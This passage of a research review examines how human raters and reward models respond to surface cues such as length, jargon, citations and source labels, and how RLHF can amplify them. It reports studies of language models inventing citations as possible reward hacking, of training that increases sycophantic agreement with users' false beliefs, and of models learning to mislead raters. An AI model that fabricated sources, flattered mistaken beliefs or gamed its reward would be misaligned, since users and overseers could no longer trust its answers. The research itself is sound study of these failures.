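For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites and discarded the original, so that any incidental effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, which required technical knowledge to judge, the three judges were the researchers themselves. The researchers also scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

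Excluding ties, the majority of raters chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose vague answers more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. AI judges, however, chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

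A reward model can thus rely on a cue more than people do. This could happen even if raters have no general preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data where only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may often have been better in other ways, and a reward model that learns the association will apply it even when the content is the same. In the rewritten pairs, people could see that the jargon added nothing, and they usually chose the plain version.

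The same explanation works less well for length. The researchers report that the correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter version. This leaves the source of the reward models' preference for length unclear. Different people judged the rewritten pairs and the Skywork comparisons, so some of the difference could come from the raters.

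The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. In one published example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a much longer one that adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and "cardiovascular system functionality". The longer version contains more information, but people might have rejected it because it is harder to read.

The researchers also measured how often a reward model disagreed with the human majority on the same pair. They call this miscalibration, and it averaged 39.4% across the five features. To reduce it, they took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature trained the reward models not to prefer an answer for the feature alone. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

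| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and the reward models' scores on a general test of quality hardly changed. But the improvement is statistically clear only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models chose responses with the feature no more often than people did, so penalising it could only move the models further from people's preferences. Anyone using this remedy should first measure whether the reward model relies on the cue more than raters do.

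After retraining, the reward models chose the longer answer much less often. This brought their overall rate closer to people's, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. Both measures are needed because two judges can each choose the longer answer a third of the time, but in different pairs.

Raters may also have disagreed too much about length for a reward model to match their verdicts. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three raters chose the same answer and two-thirds when they split two to one. The average for length was 71.9%, so raters were unanimous on only about 16% of pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but a reward model would still have struggled to predict such divided verdicts. The overall preference for shorter answers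 is more reliable than the majority's choice on any one pair.

### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

If raters judge length partly by sight, they should rely on length less when they can't see the text. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset. Some participants read the answers, and others heard a synthetic voice read the same words aloud. All participants received the two answers one after the other and scored each from 1 to 100.

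Readers and listeners both gave longer answers higher scores, but the same increase in length was associated with 4.92 extra points among readers and 3.52 among listeners. The researchers suggest that listeners have to take in every word at a fixed pace, so they can't skim or see how long an answer is. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect of length also varied with the voice, and was close to zero in follow-up tests where participants heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it.

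Asking raters to listen to answers instead of reading them affected much more than length bias, so it isn't a simple way to remove that bias from ratings of text. Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same answer for only 53 of the study's 100 prompts. Listeners' explanations more often mentioned the user and being helpful, while readers' more often mentioned detail. Listeners also took an average of 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for readers. The study had no checked labels, so it can't show which group chose the better answers.

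### Why longer answers sometimes lose

Prolific's raters, drawn from the general public, slightly favoured shorter answers, unlike voters on the arena sites. The results may differ partly because the analyses held different things constant. Prolific scored the substance of each conversation, and if its regression included that score, its estimate of the effect of length would leave out some of the benefit longer answers get from containing more. Style control doesn't measure substance, so its length coefficient includes that benefit. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote, people usually chose the shorter version when the extra words added little, which fits this explanation.

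The setting could matter as well. Prolific's participants held a conversation of at least three turns with both models, and reading six long replies is tiring. A visitor who asks one question and compares two answers side by side has less to read and more reason to judge by appearance. The models also differ. Extra length often supplies something missing from short answers, but a model that already writes several hundred words may have little useful to add.

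Differences between the raters are harder to assess. Chatbot Arena attracts people interested in AI, which might explain a preference for detailed answers. But most of Scale AI's users were casual participants who made three comparisons or fewer, and longer answers won there too. Those users were unusually well educated, with 89% holding a degree, so education could still partly explain the preference.

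An experiment with three versions of each answer would show whether raters are responding to content or length better than another regression would. One version would be short, another would add useful information, and the third would add the same number of words but no information. If raters prefer only the informative version to the short one, they are responding to content. If they prefer both longer versions to the short one by similar amounts, they are using length as a shortcut, and a model trained on their ratings can gain reward by padding.

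## Citations and source labels

The wrong answer about ibuprofen ("The two drugs act independently") would look better supported if it ended with links to two real pages about heart disease, even if neither page mentioned ibuprofen. A rater would see the links at once but would have to read both pages to learn that they don't support the answer. The rater might also see a separate cue, a label such as "written by a pharmacist" or the name of a well-known model. A model can learn to produce citations because they are part of the answer. Whoever presents the answer adds the label, so a rating project can remove it without changing the text.

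### Who wrote it

Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman studied when a source's expertise matters in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). Students heard a recorded case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The researchers told some that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and others that it would take ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the researchers attributed them to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or to a class at a local high school.

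Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the source's expertise had more influence on those who would have left before it was introduced. The experiment measured agreement with a policy, so it can't show which group judged more accurately.

A rater judging answers to other people's questions has more in common with the uninvolved students. If the analogy holds, a label should influence that rater more than someone who takes aspirin every day and wants to know about ibuprofen. But the students could evaluate an argument about exams once they had a reason to try. A patient who doesn't know enough pharmacology to evaluate a claim about drug interactions may still have to rely on who made it, however much the answer matters to them.

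Recent experiments on labelling texts as AI-generated have had mixed results. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) had people judge rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. People could not tell the human texts from the AI ones without labels, but they strongly favoured texts labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

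In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. The messages changed people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. The label had no significant effect on that change or on how accurate people thought the message was.

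Differences between the two tasks could explain the results. In the first, people expressed a preference between texts with contrasting labels, which draws attention to authorship. In the second, each person saw one message with at most one label, so there was no contrast to notice. Rating projects usually ask for comparisons, so the first result is probably the better guide to how raters would respond if they could see the labels.

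Neither experiment shows how a model's name would affect ratings. A rater may distrust AI in general but trust one company's models, or may have seen a leaderboard. A project could measure this by showing the same pair of answers to three groups of raters, one with the correct model names, one with the names swapped and one with no names. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the names, because the text would be identical.

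### What blinding protects and what it removes

Hiding the source of an output keeps the source's reputation from influencing ratings. On a public leaderboard, showing model names to voters could make a high rank self-sustaining, since voters might favour the models they already believe are best.

Raters' preference for a certain company would be harder to notice in training data. A reward model is normally given only the prompt and the answer, so it can't learn that raters favour the company. If that company's answers happen to use more bullet points, the reward model may instead learn to give higher scores to answers with bullet points.

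Blinding also removes information, because a label can be a valid cue. Imagine a yes-or-no question about medicine, two models that answer such questions correctly 90% and 70% of the time, and errors that are independent. When the models disagree, exactly one is right, and the chance that it is the better model is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

A rater who can't check an answer would judge it much more accurately by which model wrote it than by guessing. People who need the answer therefore have good reason to know its source. But this doesn't justify showing the rater the model's name, because the rating would then repeat the model's track record and add nothing about this particular answer. The people running the project can record which model wrote each answer and use its track record separately.

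Even when a model's name is hidden, regular users may recognise its style, and citations can reveal that it has searched the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat arena, with the search version's inline citations switched off to avoid biasing the votes. The search version won 143 comparisons, lost 156 and tied 245.

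On the researchers' own platform for search models, where answers normally carry citations, the version without search lost to search models by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. Citations may not explain the difference between this result and the one in the general arena, because users of the two sites ask different questions and the opponents were different. The search version also did better on factual lookups in the general arena, where voters couldn't see its citations, so searching can improve an answer in ways that voters notice even without seeing them.

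### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the answer's claim. A good citation is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, because fewer reliable sources will support the false claim. This makes the presence of a supporting source a promising cue by the checklist for judging cues. The presence of a link is a much weaker cue, since a model can attach a link to anything. The reliability of citations as a cue therefore depends on which of the two raters follow.

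Miroyan and colleagues analyzed votes from Search Arena, the part of Chatbot Arena for models with web search, which collected about 12,650 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. For roughly 800 conversations, spread evenly over eight kinds of question, the researchers downloaded the cited pages. A language model then split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The researchers included the number of claims in each category in a Bradley-Terry regression.

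Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be responding to the mere presence of citations.

The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but is less precise than the matching figures suggest. With 800 comparisons, a coefficient of this kind has a margin of error of at least about 0.14, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about 0.2. The sample was therefore too small to rule out a moderate preference for supporting citations. Similarly, the lack of a significant effect for contradicting citations doesn't mean that voters ignored them, especially if there were few to notice.

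The citation coefficients, like the one for length, are probably per standard deviation, so equal coefficients don't necessarily mean that each citation counts equally. If answers typically differ by four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, equal coefficients would mean that each irrelevant citation counted about twice as much as each supporting one. If the number of irrelevant citations varied more than the number of supporting ones, each supporting citation would count more.

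Some of the "irrelevant" citations may also have been somewhat useful. The researchers inspected them and found invented connections, but also sources on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page supported. A voter who wanted further reading might reasonably value a page on a related topic. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect how much an answer covers.

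Citation count alone had a coefficient of 0.209 across all votes. The effect was largest for questions asking for analysis and was not significant for practical guidance, such as fixing a bug. Users may rely less on citations to judge guidance because they can try the advice and see whether it works, but the study didn't test this explanation.

A cited source's name also acts as a label that tells the reader what kind of source it is. With the number of citations held fixed, voters slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms and blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057). Citing Wikipedia counted slightly against an answer (−0.071). This doesn't fit the idea that raters simply defer to the most authoritative name. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the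 question or too old for news. One voter who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia. Voters may have been judging how well a source suited the question rather than how reputable it was.

### Researchers judging scientific answers

SciArena, the platform for questions about scientific literature, produced a different result. Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 researchers from engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. All had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. They compared long answers that two models wrote from the same set of up to 30 retrieved passages and abstracts. The analysis of what citations supported used 3,000 of the platform's 20,832 votes, and a language model again classified the citations.

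The table compares the coefficients from the two platforms. Each percentage is the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature wins when the models are equally strong.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55.2%) | 0.039 (51.0%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57.2%) | 0.155 (53.9%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (56.7%) | −0.154 (46.2%), combined with contradicting |
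| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant |

SciArena's researchers favoured answers with more supporting citations and disfavoured those with more citations that didn't support the claims. The comparison with Search Arena isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. If researchers strongly disliked contradictions but didn't mind irrelevant sources, the combined coefficient could still be negative. The language model also classified citations differently, comparing each claim with the page cited for it on Search Arena, and each source with everything the answer said about it on SciArena. Still, the gap between Search Arena's 0.27 and SciArena's −0.154 is much larger than sampling error would produce.

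When the researchers judged the same pairs again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, and a second expert from a similar field agreed with them 82% of the time. On Search Arena, experts who reviewed 100 votes agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. The lower agreement on Search Arena can't explain why citations counted for more there, since random votes would pull the coefficients there towards zero.

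In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a mixed-effects regression. The regression controlled for answer length, unique content and answer order, and allowed for differences between models, subjects and question types. An increase of one standard deviation in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effect of unique content was slightly larger, at 4.2 points.

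The negative effect of citation count seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient, which came from the same platform. Part of the explanation lies in how Hou and colleagues measure diversity. They use the Shannon index,

diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is each source's share of the answer's citations. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. One that cites the same four papers twice each also scores 2, although it has eight citations. If it cites one of them five times and the others once each, it scores only 1.55. With diversity held fixed, a higher count therefore mostly means citing the same papers again, and researchers may find the repetition tiresome or see it as padding.

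Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because an answer that gained one standard deviation on both measures would still lose 1.7 points. Hou and colleagues' other controls probably matter too. Answers with more citations often say more, and Hou and colleagues removed that advantage by holding length and unique content constant. Zhao and colleagues' coefficient for citation count may include that advantage.

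Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which people with PhD-level training judged answers about research. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and count lowered it by 6.5. The answers used numbered citations with a reference list at the end, but some numbers had no entry in the list and some entries were not cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points.

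A careful rater can notice a mismatch without expertise and without opening a source, so the penalty is not evidence that raters checked whether the sources supported the claims. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, and the regression did not control for which model wrote which answer, so the size of the estimates may partly reflect other differences between the models, as Prolific's pooled odds ratios did.

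In SciArena, researchers' choices followed a better cue than those of Search Arena's voters. But without checked accuracy labels, the results don't show how often the researchers chose the more accurate answer, since a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong.

### Expertise, access and type of question

Expertise is an obvious explanation for the difference between the platforms. SciArena's answers named authors and years in the text, and a researcher who knows the field may recognise a paper and remember its findings without opening it. A member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject gets much less from a name. In lens model terms, the same citation is a more informative cue for an expert. Expertise may also affect which sources people respect. Four researchers who tried several search tools for Zhao and colleagues trusted blogs and media articles less than papers, while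 Search Arena's voters slightly favoured answers that cited blogs and community sites.

Access to the sources could matter as much. According to Hou and colleagues, the raters of both their datasets could consult the cited work. But most of Search Arena's citations pointed to web pages that voters could presumably have opened too. Whether people actually opened the sources may matter more. SciArena's recruits were trained and had agreed to work carefully, whereas a visitor to a public website could vote and leave. None of the regressions includes whether a rater opened a source, so they can't distinguish a researcher who checked a paper from one who recognised its title.

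The type of question is harder to assess. More than 80% of SciArena's questions asked for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field, or its challenges and limitations. These resemble the analytical questions on which citation count mattered most in Search Arena, but count had only a small effect in SciArena, so the form of the question doesn't seem to explain the difference. The subject could still matter, because a scientific claim usually needs a specific paper to support it, while someone choosing a laptop may be happy with several loosely related reviews.

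The existing data can't separate these explanations because the two platforms differed in several ways at once. SciArena had researchers, scientific questions, academic sources and trained participants, which Search Arena generally lacked. Both SciArena models also worked from the same passages, while Search Arena's models ran their own searches. More votes on either platform would make its coefficients more precise but wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

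An experiment could separate the effects of expertise and access to sources by having experts and non-experts rate the same answers with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none. The answers would cover both scientific and everyday questions, and half of each group would be able to open the sources. If only experts penalised the irrelevant citations, and did so whether or not they had access, expertise would be the likely cause. If both groups penalised them only when they could open the sources, the likely cause would be access. Recording which links raters opened would show whether any effect of access came from checking the sources.

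Hou and colleagues tested how errors in reference lists affect the choices of AI judges, rather than people. In each pair of ResearchQA answers, they altered one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Four open models, which couldn't look anything up, then chose between the answers. When the publication years were wrong or the words in each title were shuffled, the judges chose the altered answer 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less often. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered that rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

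For a reader checking a claim, a link to the wrong paper is at least as bad as a wrong year, but the judges were more sensitive to errors that made a reference look wrong. Yet they penalized wrong years in the past more than years in the future, which are impossible and should be easier to spot. The researchers leave open how much the judges' choices depend on whether a citation is valid.

### Invented citations

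Raters who reward the presence of citations may also reward citations to works that don't exist. Naboulsi (2026) asks in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* whether training has taught models to produce fake citations. Reward hacking here means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before querying any model.

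The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited works, and a third for works that don't exist, so that any citation would be invented. Twelve open models answered every question without a search tool. They were versions of three model families, saved before and after each stage of post-training (the fine-tuning and reward-based training that follow basic training in text prediction). The study then used databases and an AI judge with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

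Each model answered every question under four different instructions: a neutral one, a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and a request for a longer answer. The last instruction did not mention sources. The table shows the estimated share of answers containing at least one invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
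|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The study's main result is the difference between the two changes, an interaction of 47.8 points. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the rate 28.4 points more than asking for a longer answer did, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The fall in the first row is less meaningful than the rise in the second, because models without post-training often don't follow instructions and many of their answers contained no citations. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints. One of these, a version of Qwen2.5 without post-training, invented citations in 48% of answers to the neutral prompt and 72% when the prompt asked for sources. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points, and almost all of it came from the rise in post-trained models.

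The measure also counts an answer as fabricated if any one of its citations is, so an answer with more citations has more chances to fail. Holding the number of citations fixed cut the odds ratio for the fifteen-checkpoint interaction from 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore came from models citing more when asked to. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on the answers, but it differs from each citation being less likely to be real.

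A second registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise invention most for real but obscure works, because a model can't easily recall them but a plausible reference would look convincing. Invention rose from 4.8% to 56.7% on those questions, but it rose similarly for well-known works. The first twelve checkpoints gave the test only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83% at the ordinary significance threshold, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

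The timing of the rise in invented citations is also hard to explain by reward. Compared with models before post-training, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times higher after fine-tuning on example answers and about 17 times higher after preference training, so most of the increase came before preference training. Imitating examples that contain citations could teach a model to write things that look like citations, even if no one rewarded it for doing so.

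In the last part of the study, Naboulsi tested whether a crude judge would favour the post-trained models. The judge was a small preference model that was given only surface features of citations, such as their number and whether the authors and venues looked plausible, and not whether the cited works existed. On a model family it hadn't seen in training, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to about 52%, and Naboulsi concludes that the preference was almost entirely for more citations.

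That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the 52% figure mostly reflects ties. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because in most of them neither answer cited anything. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs, but 48 pairs are too few to show much about how plausible-looking details affect the choice.

The 86% figure also doesn't measure human raters' preferences. Nobody compared the answers, and half of the preference model's training examples came from post-trained models and half from models without post-training. The preference model seems to have learned which citation features are typical of post-trained text. The result shows that a reward based on counting sources would favour models that invent more of them. Search Arena's data give some reason to think that real voters favour answers with more sources, but no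 study has yet traced this preference from raters' choices through training to invented references.

Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may invent sources simply because they follow instructions and can't look anything up, even if training never rewarded fabrication. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models. The study is a single-author preprint, and only Naboulsi checked the AI judge's verdicts by hand. In a sample of 150 citations, the checking system flagged 78% of those he considered invented, and he agreed with 78% of its flags. The large differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates, and they apply to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters working from memory, not to current commercial systems with web search.

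## What training does to a cue that raters reward

Naboulsi could not establish whether a reward had taught models to invent citations. For an idealised version of RLHF, though, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a rule for exactly how a reward changes any trait of a model's answers, including tone and correctness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the rule to study sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief.

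### The covariance rule

Take a single prompt x and a trait that each answer y has to some degree, written g(x, y). For tone, g could be 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for any other. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where r is the reward. This is the usual RLHF objective with 1/β in place of the penalty weight τ, so β grows with optimisation pressure.

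The best policy under this objective has an exact form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is true only when r(x, y) − (1/β) × log(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every answer, which gives

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Z, the normaliser, is the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(β), whatever their content.

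The new average of g is therefore the starting policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives

change in g = [average of (g × exp(βr)) − (average of g) × (average of exp(βr))] / Z

with every average on the right taken over the starting policy. The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and exp(βr), so

change in g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so a trait becomes more common if it tends to go with high reward among the answers the model already gives, and rarer if it tends to go with low reward.

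When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). For a trait that is either present or absent, the direction of the change then depends only on whether answers with the trait or answers without it have the higher average reward.

Under stronger pressure, training can make the behavior with the higher average score less common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed case. In a numerical version, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 training makes it more common. At β = 1, the rare excellent corrections get enough weight that training makes agreement rarer. A short training run therefore may not show the direction of a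 longer one.

The effect of training also depends on the starting policy. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have the trait before training. If a model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training that rewards agreement will increase it only slightly, unless the difference in reward is very large.

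A similar rule applies to best-of-N selection, in which a developer draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

### The 100 answers after training

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 48 of the 60 correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones were assertive. Suppose all 100 were sampled from one model's replies to the same question. Each assertive answer gets a reward of 1 and each hedged answer gets 0, a gap that corresponds to raters choosing the assertive answer over the hedged one 73% of the time. Let β be 2.

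Since exp(2) is about 7.39,

Z = 0.64 × 7.39 + 0.36 × 1 = 5.09

assertive share after training = 0.64 × 7.39 / 5.09 = 93%

correct share after training = (0.48 × 7.39 + 0.12 × 1) / 5.09 = 72%

The covariance rule gives the same result. The covariance between correctness and exp(βr) is 0.613, and dividing it by 5.09 gives a rise of 12 percentage points from the original 60%. The small-β approximation would put the assertive share at 110%, which is impossible, so β = 2 is well outside the range where the approximation is useful.

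The model in this example became correct more often even though nobody checked its answers, because assertiveness was a valid cue. More training toward assertiveness would help only a little further. Once every answer is assertive, 75% are correct, the same share as among assertive answers at the start.

Now suppose the model instead learns to sound assertive in 95% of its answers, right and wrong alike, and still gets 60 in 100 right. Then 57 correct answers and 38 wrong ones are assertive. A rater who accepts the assertive answers and rejects the rest judges 59 of the 100 correctly, one fewer than if she accepted them all.

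| | Before training | Reweighted with β = 2 | Assertive in 95% of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive answers | 64% | 93% | 95% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Assertive answers that are correct | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Verdicts by tone that are right | 72% | 74% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 83% | 95% |

Both outcomes are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates for any real model.

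Reweighting helps users by reducing the number of wrong answers from 40 to 28 in 100, but it makes the model's answers harder for raters to judge. Training favours assertive wrong answers as strongly as assertive right ones, so a rater who goes by tone accepts 23 of the 28 wrong answers, compared with 16 of the 40 before. The false positive rate roughly doubles, from 40% to 82%.

Rewarding an assertive tone improves correctness only if, among answers to the same question, the more assertive ones are more often correct. In the reweighted example, the model sometimes gets the question right and is usually more assertive when it does, so selecting assertive answers also favors correct ones. But if a model gives the same wrong answer about ibuprofen every time and varies only its tone, reweighting those answers cannot make it right.

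An example with 100 questions, each answered once, shows the effect on the totals. The model always gets the same 60 right, sounding assertive 80% of the time, and always gets the other 40 wrong, sounding assertive 40% of the time. Before training, the expected totals are those in the first column of the table. With the same reward and β = 2, training raises the assertive shares to 97% and 83%, while correctness stays at 60%. More pressure pushes both shares towards 100%, where tone carries no information about correctness.

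Telling whether training would improve a model or only make it sound surer requires checking several sampled answers to each question, not just one.

Real training also changes parameters that affect every prompt, so a model may learn to use a firm tone in general, including on questions where it used to hedge. Hosking and colleagues observed that Llama 2 was more assertive than other models at equal quality, which is consistent with this, though those models also differed in other ways.

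### How raters' bias enters the reward

The rule takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues also trace where a reward for agreement could come from. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to score one group above the other. They summarise these comparisons as

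B = average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one

If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every such pair, B is 1. When raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and data are unlimited, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups. So if B is positive, training with a small β will increase agreement with the false belief.

B can be negative even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.02 because one near-certain loss outweighs nine narrow wins on the log-odds scale. Counting wins therefore does not reliably predict what a reward model will learn.

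Real choices never fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still gets the higher average reward if B exceeds

ε / [δ × (1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B has to exceed 0.22, the value it would have if raters chose the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every pair.

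Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias will therefore be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes that ibuprofen and aspirin don't interact is likely to approve an answer that confirms it, whereas another rater may have no opinion. A direct test would have both the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same pairs of answers.

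### Measuring the tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but adds that they aren't sure, and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

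The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They favoured correction for most prompts, but not reliably enough to keep training from reinforcing many mistakes.

The researchers next applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured it, and rarer on the others. This was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The result is still useful because it shows that a bias measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that another model wrote without them. A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before it, though this compares only one pair of models.

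The size of the tilt is less certain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may have made the answers more encouraging, and that they didn't control for length or sentiment. The reward models could have been responding partly to style. Their list of prompts also includes some where the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour. If prompts like these counted towards the 30% to 40%, some of the measured tilt was not a preference for incorrect answers.

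### A penalty for agreement

The remedy they propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. If training would not have increased agreement anyway, λ is zero. Otherwise the penalty returns agreement to exactly its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence.

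The guarantee rules out only an increase in agreement. A model that agreed with half of its users' mistakes before training would still agree with half of them afterwards.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. They tested neither version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

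The penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a user only implies a belief. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. The formula also requires the developer to know that the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The method therefore depends on checked labels for the training prompts, and it can't help with questions that nobody has been able to check.

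The same problem arises with tone. In the 100-answer example, the formula gives λ = 1 for assertiveness, which exactly cancels the reward. Assertiveness would stay at 64%, but correctness would also stay at 60% instead of rising by 12 points. Penalising a cue prevents such gains in correctness when the cue is valid and nothing else in the reward identifies correct answers.

### Raters before and after RLHF

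The rule describes what happens to answers, but it doesn't establish whether people then accept more wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks for which they had correct answers.

The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, a model had to write a Python program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average. The researchers first fine-tuned the starting models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, on example answers.

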